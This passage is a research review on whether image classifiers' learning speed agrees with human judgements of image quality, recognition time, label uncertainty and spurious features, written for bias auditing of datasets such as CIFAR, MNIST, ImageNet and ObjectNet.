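It is hard to predict from the images alone which group this will be. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, the distance between the two classes' average images explained only about 6% of the variation in how accurately a ResNet-18 distinguished them. The ranking of easy and hard pairs also changed between models. An auditor who finds many images of one group among the slow ones should therefore measure the trained network's accuracy on that group, even if the auditor finds no spurious feature.

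Giving each group the same number of training images may not be enough to correct such a gap. On FairFace, Bell and Sagun narrowed the gaps by increasing the number of training images labelled Black to about 1.6 times that of each other group. Sampling these images twice as often from the balanced dataset also helped, but less than adding new ones.

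## Do people's judgements of the data agree with learning speed?

An auditor who compares fast and slow images relies on human judgement to describe them, so it matters whether people and networks respond to the same differences. Researchers have asked people three kinds of question:

- whether an image is a good example of its class
- how hard an image is to recognise, or how uncertain its label is
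- whether a property that several images share is relevant to the class

If learning speed agrees with people's judgements of which images are good examples or difficult, it probably measures something people would recognise in the images. Only judgements of whether a cue is relevant can help show that the cue is spurious.

### Good and bad examples of a class

Carlini and colleagues showed people grids of nine random images from one class of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. Some people picked the best image in each grid and others picked the worst. The 400 participants assessed more than 100,000 images. In a side study, 50 people saw the same grids and agreed on the worst image 80% of the time but on the best one only 27% of the time, compared with 11% for random picks.

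Those percentages describe agreement between people. To compare people with networks, Carlini and colleagues ranked the images by five measures:

- the smallest change to the image that makes a network change its answer
- how much a network's output for the image changes after further training on other images
- how closely networks of different sizes agree on the image
- how confident those networks are
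- how much privacy protection, which limits the influence of any single training image, a network can have and still classify the image correctly

The study left learning speed off this list because it varied between architectures. The study therefore supports learning speed only indirectly, through its relation to measures such as confidence.

People's choices loosely followed all five rankings. For MNIST, 25% of the images that people picked as worst were in the bottom tenth of the ranking by smallest misleading change. Random picks would give 10%, and always picking the lowest-ranked of the nine images would give about 61% (1 − 0.9⁹).

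People agree little on which images are best because many 3s are about equally good. In an audit, asking people to confirm that the images learned fastest are the best would therefore be a weak test. It would be better to ask whether the images learned slowest are bad examples.

A trained network can also be confident about an image that people would consider a poor example of its class. One Fashion-MNIST image labelled "shirt" looks like a dress, but the networks classified it as a shirt with high confidence, apparently because they had memorised it.

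### How long people need to recognise an image

Recognition is easier to score than representativeness, because each answer is right or wrong. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues flashed 4,771 images of household objects on a screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern then replaced the image to interrupt visual processing, and people chose the object's name from a list of 50. Seven people saw each image at each duration. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most viewers named the object correctly.

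The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and tested it on these images after each epoch. They measured learning speed as cumulative accuracy. None of the images was in the training set, so the measure shows how early in training the network could recognise an unseen image.

The network tended to learn images later if people needed more time to recognise them, but the relationship was loose. Mayo and colleagues combined learning speed, prediction depth and the size of the smallest change to an image that misled the network to predict whether people needed a short, medium or long viewing time. The predictions were right for 47.7% of images, compared with a third for random guessing.

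Learning speed was also informative only for images that the finished network classified correctly. For misclassified images, it was low whether people recognised them at a glance or needed several seconds. Mayo and colleagues had cropped each image around the object, which removed most of the background, so their results concern the object's appearance and can't show whether a familiar background makes an image quicker to learn.

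In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning speed predicts people's mistakes. They showed people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each and recorded whether they named the animal correctly. They measured learning speed as the first epoch at which a network classified the image correctly.

Another measure predicted human errors significantly better. It was the raw score for the correct class, before conversion to a probability, from a network trained to resist small misleading changes to its images. The score had an AUC of about 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. It outperformed learning speed, prediction depth and several other measures combined, and adding those measures to it did not improve the prediction. The score became a good predictor fairly early in training, well before the network reached its final accuracy.

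Learning speed therefore seems to add little information about how hard people find an image beyond what this score provides. The comparison may somewhat understate how informative learning speed is, because the first correct epoch depends more on luck than an average over several training runs would.

Earlier researchers had measured how long people took to find the objects in each Pascal VOC image. Pliushch and colleagues averaged these response times over the images that all five of their networks classified correctly. The average mostly rose during training, so the networks tended to learn images with short response times first. As with their image statistics, this correlation is across epochs, not individual images. Object size may explain part of the correlation, since the networks learned images with large objects first and people probably find large objects sooner.

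The average response time fell at first, then rose. Pliushch and colleagues attribute the fall to random fluctuations while accuracy was low. Still, the fall means that agreement with people was weakest early in training, when networks rely most on low-level cues.

### Uncertain labels

When several people label the same image, their disagreement shows how uncertain the label is. Pliushch and colleagues used existing data of this kind for the CIFAR-10 test set. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero if everyone chooses the same class and grows as the answers spread over more classes.

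People's average uncertainty about the images that the networks agreed on fell slightly during training. It would have risen if the networks had learned the clearest images first. The link between uncertainty and learning order was weak, and the average could not change much because people were nearly unanimous about most of the images. Even so, the result gives no evidence that networks first learn the CIFAR-10 images that people are most certain about.

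*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, May 2026) found a clearer relationship on digits, though not with learning speed. The researchers recruited 480 people to label a subset of MNIST and a set of artificial digits, each blended from two different digits. For each image, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, and images received six sets of answers on average. The researchers measured uncertainty as the share of people who answered "unsure" at least once.

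They then trained three small networks in two ways. One used only the most common human label for each image. The other used soft labels, which divide the probability among the digits according to people's answers. If most people see a 7 and a few see a 1, for example, the soft label might be 80% "7" and 20% "1". On MNIST, the rank correlations between people's uncertainty and the network's confidence were:

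| Network | Most common label | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | −0.34 | −0.62 |
| Two hidden layers | −0.36 | −0.71 |
| LeNet | −0.47 | −0.70 |

The correlations are negative because the networks were less confident about images that people found uncertain. The correlations in the last column are stronger partly because soft labels contain information about which images people disagreed on. The training setup in the middle column is closer to ordinary training and shows a moderate relationship.

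Pavlovic and colleagues measured confidence over the last 5 of 40 epochs, when the networks had largely stopped changing. An image that a network learned in epoch 2 could therefore have the same confidence as one it learned in epoch 30. The correlations show that trained networks are less confident about some of the digits that people find ambiguous, but they don't show that networks learn those digits late.

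Relabelling also changed the most common label for about 3% of the MNIST images and about a third of the artificial ones. MNIST's original labels record what the writer intended, so a digit meant as a 7 keeps that label even if most people read it as a 1. A network may learn such an image late even though its label is correct in that sense.

*Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (Huang, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether trained networks classify a harder image correctly only if they also get the easier ones right. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of easy, medium and hard images, such as a dog in full view or one mostly hidden by leaves, and an image generator produced the images. For most networks, this held in more than 85% of the sets of easy, medium and hard images.

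That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a network whose mistakes are independent could also follow the rule most of the time. If it were right on 90% of easy images, 80% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones, it would follow the rule in 80% of sets. The difficulty levels also came from a language model instead of people, and the networks had finished training, so the study provides little evidence about whether people's judgements agree with learning speed.

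### Is the shared property relevant?

These judgements of quality or difficulty don't show which property a network uses. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) asked people about this directly in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They replaced the last layer of a ResNet-50 with one that used only about 20 to 30 of the network's 2,048 internal features for each ImageNet class, and looked for features that two classes shared.

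For each of these features, five people saw six images, the three from each of two classes that activated it most strongly. One task showed xylophones and ice lollies. They said whether the images shared a pattern, described it in their own words, and marked whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. Using two classes helps because images of a single class have many things in common, most of which may have nothing to do with the feature.

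Wong and colleagues also checked some of the answers by editing images. People had noticed that the network associated water with snorkels and chain-link fences with baseball players. Adding water to pictures of other things made the network predict snorkels, and adding a fence made it predict baseball players, so in these cases people had correctly identified cues that the network used.

People named colour and shape most often, perhaps partly because the instructions gave "red color" as an example of a pattern. Wong and colleagues counted a pattern as spurious only if it belonged to the surroundings, because people can check this easily. By that rule, the red colour of a 3 can't be spurious because it is part of the object, even though colour is irrelevant to which digit is shown.

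In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used a similar definition on a larger scale. They combined new annotations with those of an earlier study to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five important features for each. For each feature, five people looked at images that activated it strongly, with heat maps of the relevant regions, and decided whether it focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs were spurious.

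The same feature can be relevant to one class and spurious for another. A feature that responded to flowers counted as core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. People also disagreed about what some features showed. For the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, two people thought a feature focused on the animal, and three thought it focused on the background or a separate object. Those three mostly mentioned the mountain, and if one of them had voted differently, the feature would have counted as core.

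To check whether these judgements predicted failures, Wang and colleagues ranked the images in each affected class by how strongly they activated its spurious features. All 89 models they tested were less accurate overall on the lowest-ranked images, which lacked the usual cues. In some classes the pattern reversed because the cue was more strongly associated with a different class. This supports a bias audit better than agreement about image quality does, because the models did worse without the cues people had identified.

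Neither study measured learning speed. Researchers could combine the two approaches by checking whether, within each of the 357 classes that have a spurious cue, networks first learn the images where that cue is strongest. For colour, they would instead have to ask people whether an object of another colour would still belong to the class. Most people would say yes for the digit 3 or a school bus, but might hesitate over an orange.

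Describing an image's visible properties is not enough to explain its difficulty either. Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between minimum viewing time and the annotations in ImageNet-X, where people labelled ImageNet images for 16 factors, such as pose and lighting.

### Why agreement does not rule out a bias

People and networks can agree about most images even if the network uses only a spurious feature. Take 1,000 3s, of which 95% are red and the rest green, and suppose that 90% of each colour are neatly written. A person judges only neatness, while a network learns every red 3 quickly and every green 3 slowly:

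| Images | Number | Person's judgement | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neat red 3s | 855 | Good | Fast |
| Messy red 3s | 95 | Poor | Fast |
| Neat green 3s | 45 | Good | Slow |
| Messy green 3s | 5 | Poor | Slow |

The person's judgements and the network's learning speed agree on 860 images, or 86%, although they depend on entirely different things. Chance alone would produce this much agreement, so a correlation would be zero and expose the problem. But if the network also learned neat 3s sooner than messy ones of the same colour, the correlation would be positive and the network would still be biased. A person would consider a neat red 3 an excellent example of its class, but training on it also leads the network to use colour.

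People may share the bias. Someone asked to pick the most representative waterbird may choose a duck on a lake, because that is where people usually see ducks. Mayo and colleagues observed that the images people recognised fastest looked like typical examples of their class. A familiar setting could make an image seem typical to a person and quick for a network to learn, in which case the bias would increase the agreement between people's judgements and learning speed.

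### Images that are easy for people but slow for the network

The examples in the table where people's judgements and learning speed disagree are more useful to an auditor than those where they agree. The network is slow to learn the 45 neat green 3s, which people find clear, and quick to learn the 95 messy red 3s, which people find unclear. In both groups, colour explains the learning speed better than neatness does.

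Human recognition could also help to separate the different kinds of slow image. If people quickly give an image the same label as the dataset does, the label is probably right and the object clear. Keeping only these images would exclude most mislabelled and smudged digits. It would leave the green 3s, but also some rare images, such as 1s with serifs, which Carlini and colleagues found form a small group of their own in MNIST. People can presumably read these 1s easily, although a network is trained on few of them. The auditor would therefore still have to check whether the remaining images lack a property that most of their class shares.

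Mayo and colleagues come closest to measuring this kind of disagreement. Half of their images came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a test set of photographs that people took in their homes. ObjectNet's creators designed it to reduce the biases of ordinary collections. A ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet had the following accuracy:

| Minimum viewing time | ImageNet images | ObjectNet images |
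|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4% | 80.3% |
| 50 ms | 95.5% | 79.7% |
| 100 ms | 85.2% | 62.9% |
| 150 ms | 84.7% | 53.3% |
| 250 ms | 79.6% | 44.8% |
| 10 s | 64.7% | 27.0% |

People found ImageNet and ObjectNet about equally hard, but the network made more errors on ObjectNet. Even among images that people recognised in 17 milliseconds, it misclassified about 6% of those from ImageNet and 20% of those from ObjectNet. Mayo and colleagues also note that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet when difficulty is measured by learning speed or prediction depth, but not when it is measured by viewing time.

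One explanation is that the network relied on cues that are common in ImageNet and rarer in ObjectNet. Since the images were cropped, these cues would mostly be properties of the object itself, such as its usual angle, colour or lighting. But the two collections may also differ in other ways, such as photo quality. Mayo and colleagues did not look for a cue that the misclassified images lacked.

One of the spurious features that Wang and colleagues found for the class "lighter", a flame in the dark, might be such a cue. They remark that the lighters without the usual cues are far easier to see than those with them. A network that relied on a bright flame against a dark background might learn the clearer pictures later. Their remark is about a few pictures, and they did not measure viewing time or learning speed for them.

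A direct test would compare images that people recognise quickly but a network learns late with images of the same class that are easy for both. If the first group lacked a colour or background that the second group shared, researchers could change that property and retrain the network. They would have to use uncropped images to keep the background cues. Mayo and colleagues estimate that measuring viewing times for a few hundred images costs hundreds of dollars, so an auditor could test the images the network learns slowest in each class, plus a random sample for comparison, without showing people the whole dataset.
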